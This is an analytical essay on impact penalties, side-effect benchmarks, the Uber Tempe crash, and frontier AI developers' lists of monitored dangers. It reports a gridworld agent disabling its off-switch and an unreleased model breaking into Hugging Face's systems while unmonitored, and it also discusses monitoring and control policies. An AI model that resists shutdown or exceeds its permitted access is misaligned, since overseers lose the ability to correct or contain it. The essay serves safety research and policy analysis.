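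Nobody needs to care about the variables an impact penalty tracks. They work as tripwires because an AI that set out to take over the world would disturb some of them on the way, and it would struggle to keep millions or billions of them steady. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, give the example of the moon disappearing, which everyone would call a large impact because of its effects on other things, whether or not they care about the moon.

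The designer still writes the list of facts. Armstrong and Levinstein say the facts should be as varied as possible and must not depend too directly on whether the AI is on. The AI's own electricity consumption is therefore unsuitable, but the whole county's may be fine. The designer also decides how finely to divide each quantity. This method is much better suited to preventing catastrophes than household accidents. A robot arm that hits a cat doesn't affect the air pressure in Dhaka or the Shanghai stock exchange, so the cat isn't protected unless somebody adds a fact about cats, or about something that reliably changes when a cat is hurt.

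Taken literally, the formula can also miss a large change. Thirty yes-or-no facts make about a billion cells. Suppose the future is equally likely to land in any cell in one half of them with the AI off, and in any cell in the other half with the AI on. The two sets of futures have nothing in common, yet R is less than two in a billion, because no single cell is more probable than that. Adding up the differences over all the cells would reveal the change, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the formula.

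Naiff and Goel restate the proposal so that it compares the values of the facts directly and takes the expected size of the largest gap. That removes the defect, but the designer must now choose a unit for each fact, and that choice determines how much the fact counts. For example, a change in air pressure of 1,000 pascals is also a change of about 0.01 atmospheres, so it will dominate the penalty or barely affect it depending on the unit.

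Armstrong later argued against choosing the facts by physical size, in a passage that Naiff and Goel quote. Suppose the AI works out that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets in a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. Putting the deaths first on the list therefore requires someone to judge that they matter more than the orbits.

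### Counting what the agent can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues wanted a penalty that did not define disruption by "predefined state features" at all. They start from reachability. For two states x and y, let

Reach(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ = 1, this is simply the highest probability with which the agent can get to y.

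One could penalise the agent for making the baseline state hard to reach, but this penalty hits its maximum at the first irreversible act. After breaking one vase, the agent could break ninety-nine more at no extra cost. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(Reach(b; y) − Reach(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over every state y in the set S. The more states the agent puts out of reach, the more it pays.

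The average in this formula gives every state the same weight, and the designer decides what the states are, so the designer's choices affect the penalty even though the formula contains no list of valuable things. Suppose a kitchen robot's states record only whether the cat is hurt and how many of nine slices of bread remain, which makes twenty states. The robot can neither heal the cat nor replace the bread, and γ = 1. Hurting the cat puts ten of the twenty states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Using up the bread puts eighteen out of reach, for a penalty of 0.9. The worst injury would also have a penalty of 0.9 if the designer had recorded ten degrees of injury instead of two, and there would be no penalty for hurting the cat if the designer had left it out of the states.

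Because people value some states much more than others, Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, which the agent could learn from human feedback. They also say the exact calculation is impractical outside small worlds, where an agent might instead use a set of representative states. Both changes bring back a judgement about which differences matter.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

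Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces reachable states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of that kind the agent could collect in the long run if it took action a now. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

divided by a scaling term so that the size of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter. The agent pays for any action that changes how well it could pursue the auxiliary goals, in either direction. Increases count because an agent that dodges being switched off becomes better able to pursue nearly everything.

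Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues used reward functions that gave every state an arbitrary reward between 0 and 1, and about five of these functions were enough to prevent side effects in one of their test worlds. They infer that goals that look unrelated tend to depend on the same things. For example, breaking an expensive machine interferes with making many kinds of widget, and so probably also with the goal the designer should have written.

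Their test worlds, published in 2019, were gridworlds, which are small grids where an agent moves one square at a time. In each world, the agent could cause one particular side effect, and the researchers deducted points for it without showing the agent the deduction.

| Gridworld | What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
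| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The relative reachability agent here used the older inaction baseline and ignored increases. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with their own settings, so the table is stronger evidence that the settings matter than that goals are better than states. Krakovna and colleagues later found that both measures behaved well with the stepwise baseline in gridworlds built around the sushi, the vase and a box.

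Both sets of tests gave the agent a complete description of a very small world. The crate and the person were already in the state, so we can't learn from the results what happens to things the state leaves out. Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight weights for each penalty in each gridworld and kept the one that scored best on what the designers really wanted, though the agent never saw that score.

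In attainable utility preservation, the designer's judgement enters through the auxiliary goals. If none of them refers to trout eggs, and a river without eggs is just as easy to control, then washing the eggs away changes no Qᵢ and incurs no penalty. Random goals over all states would register the loss, provided that the states include the eggs. Turner and colleagues speculate that when the agent can see only part of its world, a few goals related to its work would do better than random ones. They imagine training an agent first to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using those skills as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious task. This sounds sensible, and it means that the designer chooses vases, cleanliness and widgets as the things to protect.

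The method also protects the agent's own abilities, which are at best a stand-in for anyone else's interests. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this objection, and its own safety test measures harm to whoever the AI is supposed to care for. Naiff and Goel add that an agent with great power can do a lot of damage while keeping its options open. It may also get around a limit on its own power by building a second agent, whose abilities the penalty doesn't count. The twenty-billion-question measure avoids that loophole because it counts changes to the world regardless of who made them.

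### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a more demanding test, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Green patterns, which are worth no points, often lie in the way, and a careless agent easily destroys them.

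SafeLife's safety score compares where the green cells end up with where they would have been without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley write that it "would be cheating" to train an agent with an explicit penalty for touching green cells, because the question is whether it can avoid damage it hasn't been warned about. They chose green cells as the ones that count. An agent can disturb yellow cells without lowering its safety score, and these grow back because "spawner" cells keep producing them. SafeLife therefore tests whether a general penalty happens to match one human judgement that the agent can't see.

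Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation there with a single auxiliary goal. They let an agent wander at random, trained a small neural network to compress what it saw into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. They did not choose this reward with green cells in mind. They compared the result with the same training algorithm without a penalty, and with a naive penalty that counted the cells that differed from their starting state.

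In the easiest building task, the attainable-utility agent caused 28 per cent of the side effects of the agent with no penalty and earned slightly more reward. In a harder building task with more green cells, it caused 63 per cent and earned less. In the task of removing red cells, it prevented only a quarter of the damage. The agent with the naive penalty caused far fewer side effects in the last two tasks but earned less reward in both. Hardly anything on those boards moved by itself, so the naive penalty's count of changed cells was close to a count of damaged green cells. When the researchers added spawners, which change the board constantly, the naive agent wandered about and usually earned nothing, while the attainable-utility agent caused 39 per cent of the side effects of the agent with no penalty and earned 111 per cent of that agent's reward.

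These results are good for a number that nobody selected to mean anything, and they are the best evidence that the original hope was at least partly right. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder at once. They couldn't explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, when more goals had helped in the gridworlds. The method also seems to depend on green patterns being hard to rebuild. Nothing in it would protect something people treasure if an agent could easily put it back, and it would protect fragile things that nobody wants.

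The earlier gridworld and SafeLife experiments used small agents trained from scratch in artificial worlds. Later work has tended to keep the form of the penalty while specifying what it should protect. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) stays close to the original, with a side-effect penalty that uses the stepwise baseline and averages the losses across a set of imagined value functions. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts an explicit harm rate, measured against a reference action, from the outcome. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites side-effect penalties as forerunners, but trains its tool-using models partly on examples that a verifier has labelled as bad.

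Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scorers, which can be other AI models. They used five scorers for a set of text adventure games, covering harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Their system raises λ after a violation and lowers it otherwise, aiming at a violation rate chosen in advance. In one game, with a target of 15 per cent, violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent with no loss of reward. This improves on guessing λ, but it requires someone to recognise a violation soon after it happens. The five scorers are also a list of what matters, which impact penalties were meant to make unnecessary.

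### Can a penalty do without a notion of value?

Lindner and colleagues argue that it can't. They describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and can choose between reactions with different waste products. The designer penalises the mass of waste to limit the plant's impact.

Suppose both reactions earn a reward of 10 a day, but one releases ten tonnes of oxygen and the other releases one tonne of poison. With a penalty of λ per tonne, the oxygen reaction is worth 10 − 10λ, the poisonous one 10 − λ, and shutting down 0. The AI picks the poisonous reaction for any λ between 0 and 10 and shuts the plant down above 10, so no positive weight makes it choose the harmless reaction. A designer who follows the usual advice, starting with a high λ and lowering it until the AI does something useful, will go from a plant that is shut down to one that releases poison. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned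 that the safe range for the weight might be very narrow or might not exist.

A penalty on change also discourages unexpected benefits. If the AI found a free way to capture carbon dioxide alongside its other work, it would be penalized for using it. Attainable utility preservation can distinguish good changes from bad ones only if the designer chooses auxiliary goals that reflect the difference, and Lindner and colleagues regard how to choose those goals as an open problem.

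Naiff and Goel accept that impact depends on what people care about, but argue that a rough notion of impact is easier to learn than a full account of human values. It only has to be accurate for the small changes the agent may make, and beyond those it only has to steer the agent back. They add that people agree more about impact than about value, and that even Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful. If the measure has to err, it can err towards caution by treating harmless things as serious. They suggest training a model on people's ratings of impact, much as developers train chatbots on people's ratings of answers.

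This reply is persuasive for large changes. A system that rated the invasion of Poland, the loss of the moon and the death of a city as very high impact, but ranked them in the wrong order, would still be worth having. The reply is harder to apply to the chemical plant, because the mass penalty already errs towards caution. It penalises oxygen as heavily as poison, so the AI prefers a little poison to a lot of oxygen. Overrating harmless effects is safe when the AI has the option of doing nothing, but when it has to choose between two effects, the error can push it towards the worse one. A rough notion of impact is enough to rule out extreme changes, but everyday choices about waste, noise or a neighbour's cat need a finer one.

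### Asking the user

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), the agent asks which features it may change instead of trying to measure its impact. It sorts features into free (it knows it may change them), locked (it knows it must not) and unknown (it hasn't been told). It treats unknown features as locked until it hears otherwise, and looks for the best plan that changes no locked or unknown feature, a strict rule that leaves no weight to tune.

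Asking about every unknown feature would exhaust the user, so the problem is to find the questions worth asking. In the main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can, in a building with a carpet, three boxes and three doors. The fastest route crosses the carpet and makes it dirty. The alternative is to go through door d1, which is already open, and then open door d2. The robot can reach d2 by moving box b1, more slowly by moving box b2, or more slowly still by going around all the boxes. The user may object to any of these changes, since a box may hold something fragile and an open door may let the cat out.

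The robot finds the relevant features by imagining the user's answers:

1. If it may change everything, it takes the carpet route, so the carpet is relevant.
2. If the carpet is locked, it moves b1 and opens d2, so both of those are relevant.
3. If b1 is locked as well, it moves b2 and opens d2, so b2 is relevant.
4. If the carpet and both boxes are locked, it walks round the boxes and opens d2, which adds nothing new.
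5. If the carpet and d2 are both locked, it has no permitted route.

These five cases cover all sixteen combinations of locked and free for the four relevant features. For instance, if only b1 is locked, the robot still takes the carpet.

The robot never asks about box b3 or door d3. The best plan leaves both alone whatever the user would say about the other features, so an answer about them couldn't change what the robot does. The user may still care about them. Door d3 leads outside, for example, and may matter a lot to the cat. This is a better reason to leave a feature out than a guess that nobody minds, but it holds only for this task, because the robot might need d3 if the switch were somewhere else.

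Even the relevant features may be too many to ask about, so Zhang and colleagues let the robot ask one question covering k features. Write q for the set it asks about, c for the set the user would in fact let it change, and u(q, c) for the value of its best safe plan after the answer. The maximum regret of q is

MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)],

where q′ is any other set of k features. This is the most the robot could lose by asking about q when another question would have served it better. The minimax-regret rule is to choose the q for which this worst loss is smallest.

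An example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. The carpet route takes 6 steps, the route past b1 takes 9, the route past b2 takes 10, and the walk round the boxes takes 14. The rule is meant for a robot that already has a safe plan and wants a better one, so the example also includes a 40-step detour that changes nothing. The robot may ask about two features.

| Features asked about | Worst case: the user allows only | Steps after the best question | Steps after this question | Maximum regret |
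|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet, d2 | b1, d2 | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| Carpet, b1 | b1, d2 | 9 | 40 | 31 |
| Carpet, b2 | b1, d2 | 9 | 40 | 31 |
| b1, d2 | Carpet | 6 | 40 | 34 |
| b2, d2 | Carpet | 6 | 40 | 34 |
| b1, b2 | Carpet | 6 | 40 | 34 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and d2. Permission to move a box is useless without permission to open the door behind it.

Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm in 1,500 simulated trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets, any of which the user might want kept clean. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and took much less time when the robot could ask about many carpets. A simpler method that adds features to the question greedily did about as well when the robot could ask about very few carpets or nearly all of them. The new algorithm's advantage over this method was greatest in between, for example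 when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. The trials involved no people, so they measured how well the robot chose its questions but not how well anyone would answer them.

The method assumes a single user whose answers are final, and it has no procedure for when members of a household disagree about the carpet. It also assumes that the robot has a complete and correct model of the effects of its actions. If the model doesn't include the draught that slams d3 when d2 opens, the robot will conclude that d3 is irrelevant and never ask the user about it.

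Most importantly, the robot in Zhang and colleagues' method can ask only about features someone has already named. It keeps those features locked until the user frees them, but it can change any other feature without asking, because it has no way to notice the change. Krakovna and colleagues criticize the approach as not general because it relies on state features, although their own penalty depends on the states someone has given it.

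Lindner and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that a high penalty prompts the agent to ask a person for feedback. The penalty could then be the same for oxygen and poison, as long as it was high enough to prompt a question before the plant released either one. A person could then say whether the release was acceptable. This is probably the best use for a crude measure of impact. At the sluice gate, a camera on the gravel might be enough to trigger a question, but the person answering would need to know that the gravel held eggs.

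## Monitors: which conditions and behaviours are watched for

Anyone who builds a monitor has to decide which variables it reads and which values should trigger an alarm. A camera pointed at the gravel, for example, can show that the gravel has shifted but not that the water has lost its oxygen.

Developers of automated cars and of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have written down many of these decisions, so readers can trace who made them.

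### The conditions a car is designed for

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a developer has designed an automated vehicle to drive. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traces the concept to a federal policy of September 2016. Under that policy, an ODD should cover the vehicle's speed range, road types, geographic area and environmental conditions such as weather.

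SAE International defines the operational design domain (ODD) in J3016, its standard on levels of driving automation. ISO 34503, published in 2023, sorts the conditions in an ODD into scenery, environment and moving elements such as traffic. These standards give developers a shared vocabulary for describing an ODD clearly, but the developer decides which conditions a particular car should be able to handle.

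Uber's self-driving division set a top speed of 45 miles per hour for its tests in Tempe, Arizona. It allowed urban and rural roads but no highways, and ruled out heavy rain and falling or accumulated snow. It set no limit on lighting, so the cars could drive themselves at night. The software enforced the geographic limit by letting an operator switch it on only along a route that Uber had mapped. Uber relied on the operator to respect other limits, such as those on weather.

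Nobody outside Uber had to approve this list. Federal safety self-assessments were voluntary, and Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across an avenue about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The road was dry and lit, and the car was on a mapped route at just under 45 miles per hour. These conditions were all within Uber's operational design domain (ODD), so a monitor that checked only the ODD would have raised no alarm. The ODD covered roads, speed and weather but not what people on the road might do, such as crossing away from a crosswalk.

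The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", with no separate class for animals or wheelchair users. It then predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a typical "goal" for its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to "other" objects and assumed they would stay where they were.

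The software also assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still use the pedestrian's speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions when predicting its path.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
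| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

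The software therefore had Herzberg's position for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross in front of the car. It could predict a crossing between crosswalks only for something it had classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

When the software finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary violent manoeuvres. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid the crash, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The software sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

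Based on estimates from the NTSB's figures, the car would have had enough room to stop if the software had made a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact. At that point, the car was moving at about 20 metres per second and was roughly 48 metres from the point of impact. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase the braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop: 26 while the braking built up and 16 at full strength. At 1.2 seconds before impact, only 22 metres remained, and the car would have covered them before the braking reached full strength.

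People at Uber already knew that pedestrians crossed between crosswalks. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they occasionally met such pedestrians, and Uber's training prepared operators for them. But investigators found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). Crossing at the crash site was illegal, and signs on the median prohibited it, but the median also had a brick pattern that looked like a path. A list of pedestrian behaviours would include jaywalking if it were based on the operators' experience rather than on what pedestrians are supposed to do.

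The missing goal was one of several causes. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was streaming a television show on her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. To avoid possible radar interference, Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Volvo's simulations suggested that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

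Uber resumed testing nine months later with software that could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point and that kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. The speed of these changes suggests that the main obstacle was not technical. The NTSB recommended that the federal road safety regulator make self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them, and that Arizona have a group of experts review applications before allowing tests. Both measures would let people outside a company ask how its software handles jaywalkers before road tests began.

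### What AI developers promise to track

Frontier AI developers publish safety policies that list the dangers they will test new models for. If a model reaches a threshold in a listed category, the developer typically promises to add safeguards, or to stop if it can't add enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers as they stood in December 2025. The table shows seven of them.

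| Developer | Dangers covered |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber operations; autonomous AI research |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons |
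| xAI | Malicious use, including weapons; loss of control |
| NVIDIA | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |
| Cohere | Malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation; harmful outputs, such as illegal discrimination and insecure code |

Most of the twelve cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and half cover automated AI research. Only NVIDIA and Cohere list discrimination.

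Changes to OpenAI's list show how much it depends on the test for inclusion. The first framework, from December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy, and described a process for identifying "unknown unknowns". The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), appeared in April 2025 and tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

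- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools available in, for instance, 2021, at the same scale or cost.
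- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it once the process has begun.

A risk can therefore be left off the list because it is small or because it is hard to test. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list of "research categories", which it studies but doesn't fully track, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse to help with building weapons. Chang and colleagues left hygiene out of their robot benchmark for a similar reason, since their simulator couldn't show dirt.

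Persuasion is no longer on either of OpenAI's lists. OpenAI said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risks do not fit its criteria, but it did not say which criteria they fail. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would deal with persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) pointed out that recent OpenAI models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion.

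The definition of severe harm probably explains much of the decision. If AI-written propaganda swung a national election, OpenAI's definition would count that as severe harm only if it led to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to enormous economic damage. A gradual change in what people believe might also fail the last criterion, because its effects are slow and other people can argue back. No measurement of a model's persuasiveness would change either result.

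OpenAI reasonably argues that testing a model before release is a poor way to detect harms that depend on how millions of people use it. But without the persuasion category, the framework no longer sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must hold back a model. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be shifting persuasion from a core risk to a broader societal and regulatory question. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

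In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected to the removal of persuasion and to the plausibility criterion. Mowshowitz thinks a developer who will "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is doomed, particularly where a model can act autonomously. This is the problem of the unlisted side effect again, since a criterion that requires a causal path excludes every danger whose path nobody has worked out. But a developer can't design a test for a danger that nobody can describe. A general search for surprises, like the one OpenAI promised in 2023, is probably the best available answer, though outsiders would struggle to check how well the developer had searched.

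### Manipulation returns to the list

Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It was concerned that people could misuse a model to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. Both companies restrict their thresholds to severe harm, so they disagree either about whether manipulation can be that harmful or about whether a developer's own tests are the right place to catch it.

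The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign the code to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. OpenAI signed the code, so it must assess harmful manipulation even though its own framework leaves that risk out.

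Signatories still decide how much manipulation is unacceptable. Measure 4.1, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, requires them to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. A company could satisfy this by setting a very high top tier, unless the regulator objected.

California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the law defines "catastrophic risk". The definition includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes over a billion dollars of damage, if a frontier model contributes in one of several listed ways. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Better measurements of AI models can't settle which threshold is right,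 because the disagreement is about how bad an outcome must be before a developer has to plan for it.

OpenAI's 2025 criteria were still in use in autumn 2026. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was already planning a replacement, and had said in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. By late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was also working on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs before they continue.

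One reason for the revision was that, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Cybersecurity was on OpenAI's list of dangers throughout, but the list offered no protection without a monitor running on the model.

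OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one called Sol. Detectors check every token, or fragment of text, that the model produces, which adds roughly 20 per cent to computing costs. The rule depends on someone correctly judging how capable a new model is.

### One number instead of a list

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed an additional measure that requires no list of dangers. Developers would agree on limits to a model's general ability, measured partly by perplexity, and would pass each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Like an impact penalty, a limit on general ability might prevent harms that nobody has thought to name.

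Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ and perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the models that began solving open mathematical problems. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data.

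Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI with Pachocki, followed with their own proposal on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a series of agreed limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase.

Perplexity has an advantage over limits on computing power. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. A limit on computing misses those gains, while perplexity reflects the ones that improve pretraining. Tenobrus of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this argument in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz also considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

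Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could easily game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they train a model by rewarding good outputs.

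Kaplan's figures illustrate the first drawback. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Anthropic uses. The difference comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining, so a rule based only on loss would miss it.

Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so their losses aren't comparable. A developer near a limit could switch to code that is harder to predict, which would raise its model's loss without making the model less capable. An outsider who can't see the code would have trouble detecting the switch.

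The third drawback has some independent support. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad capability index still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight reasoning frontier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts it will carry over neatly, because companies under a cap would shift their effort to the later stages, the only ones left to improve, which would make the cap even less effective.

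As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, pressure moves to whatever the chosen measure leaves out. Kaplan thinks more reinforcement learning may be the more dangerous path, so a cap on perplexity alone could make things worse. But Pachocki proposed limits based on loss together with other measurements, and Kaplan offered to collaborate on shared ones. Which other measurements to include and who should check them remain in dispute. According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's essays called for outside checks, while Kaplan suggested placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

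### Who can overrule a developer's list

Within OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, approves the description of each tracked danger and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. OpenAI also provides for outside testing, but only when it judges that a model warrants it and suitable testers are available. Employees can report suspected violations of the framework, which helps if colleagues ignore a listed danger but much less if the danger was never listed.

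The staff who do this work also matter. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which four outside organisations assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and includes procedures for agreeing on the scope of the work, settling disputes and publishing results. The assessors may well notice a danger that OpenAI's list leaves out. They can put pressure on the company by publishing what they find, but OpenAI's leadership still decides what to track.

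Governments can go further. The European code adds manipulation to the list of any company that signs it. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026 if they break the law's requirements. Arizona always had the power to stop Uber's road tests, and its governor used it eight days after Herzberg's death.

The newest American arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due under the accord.

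If those standards only require a company to follow its own policy, nobody can use them to fault OpenAI for not tracking persuasion. They would provide grounds for that criticism if they named dangers that every company must track, or required companies to justify what they leave out. Even then, the accord is voluntary, so a company that disagreed with the standards could withdraw.

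## Whether relevance is a matter of fact or of value

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked dangers in the same year that Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own. If facts alone determine which features matter, one company must have made a mistake, and researchers could hope to find out which. If the answer also depends on people's values, more research alone may never settle the dispute.

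### The ugly duckling theorem

An engineer who wants to avoid judgements of value can't simply merge the states of the world that share the most descriptions and track the remaining differences. In the 1960s Satosi Watanabe proved that this method works only if some descriptions count for more than others. He named the result after Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling because, if all descriptions count equally, the duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

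Suppose a tabby cat, a black cat or a red cushion might be in the path of the microwave door. Any yes-or-no description picks out a group of these objects, and seven such groups have at least one member.

| Description | Tabby cat | Black cat | Red cushion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | Yes | No | No |
| Black | No | Yes | No |
| Red | No | No | Yes |
| A cat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Not black | Yes | No | Yes |
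| One colour all over | No | Yes | Yes |
| An object | Yes | Yes | Yes |

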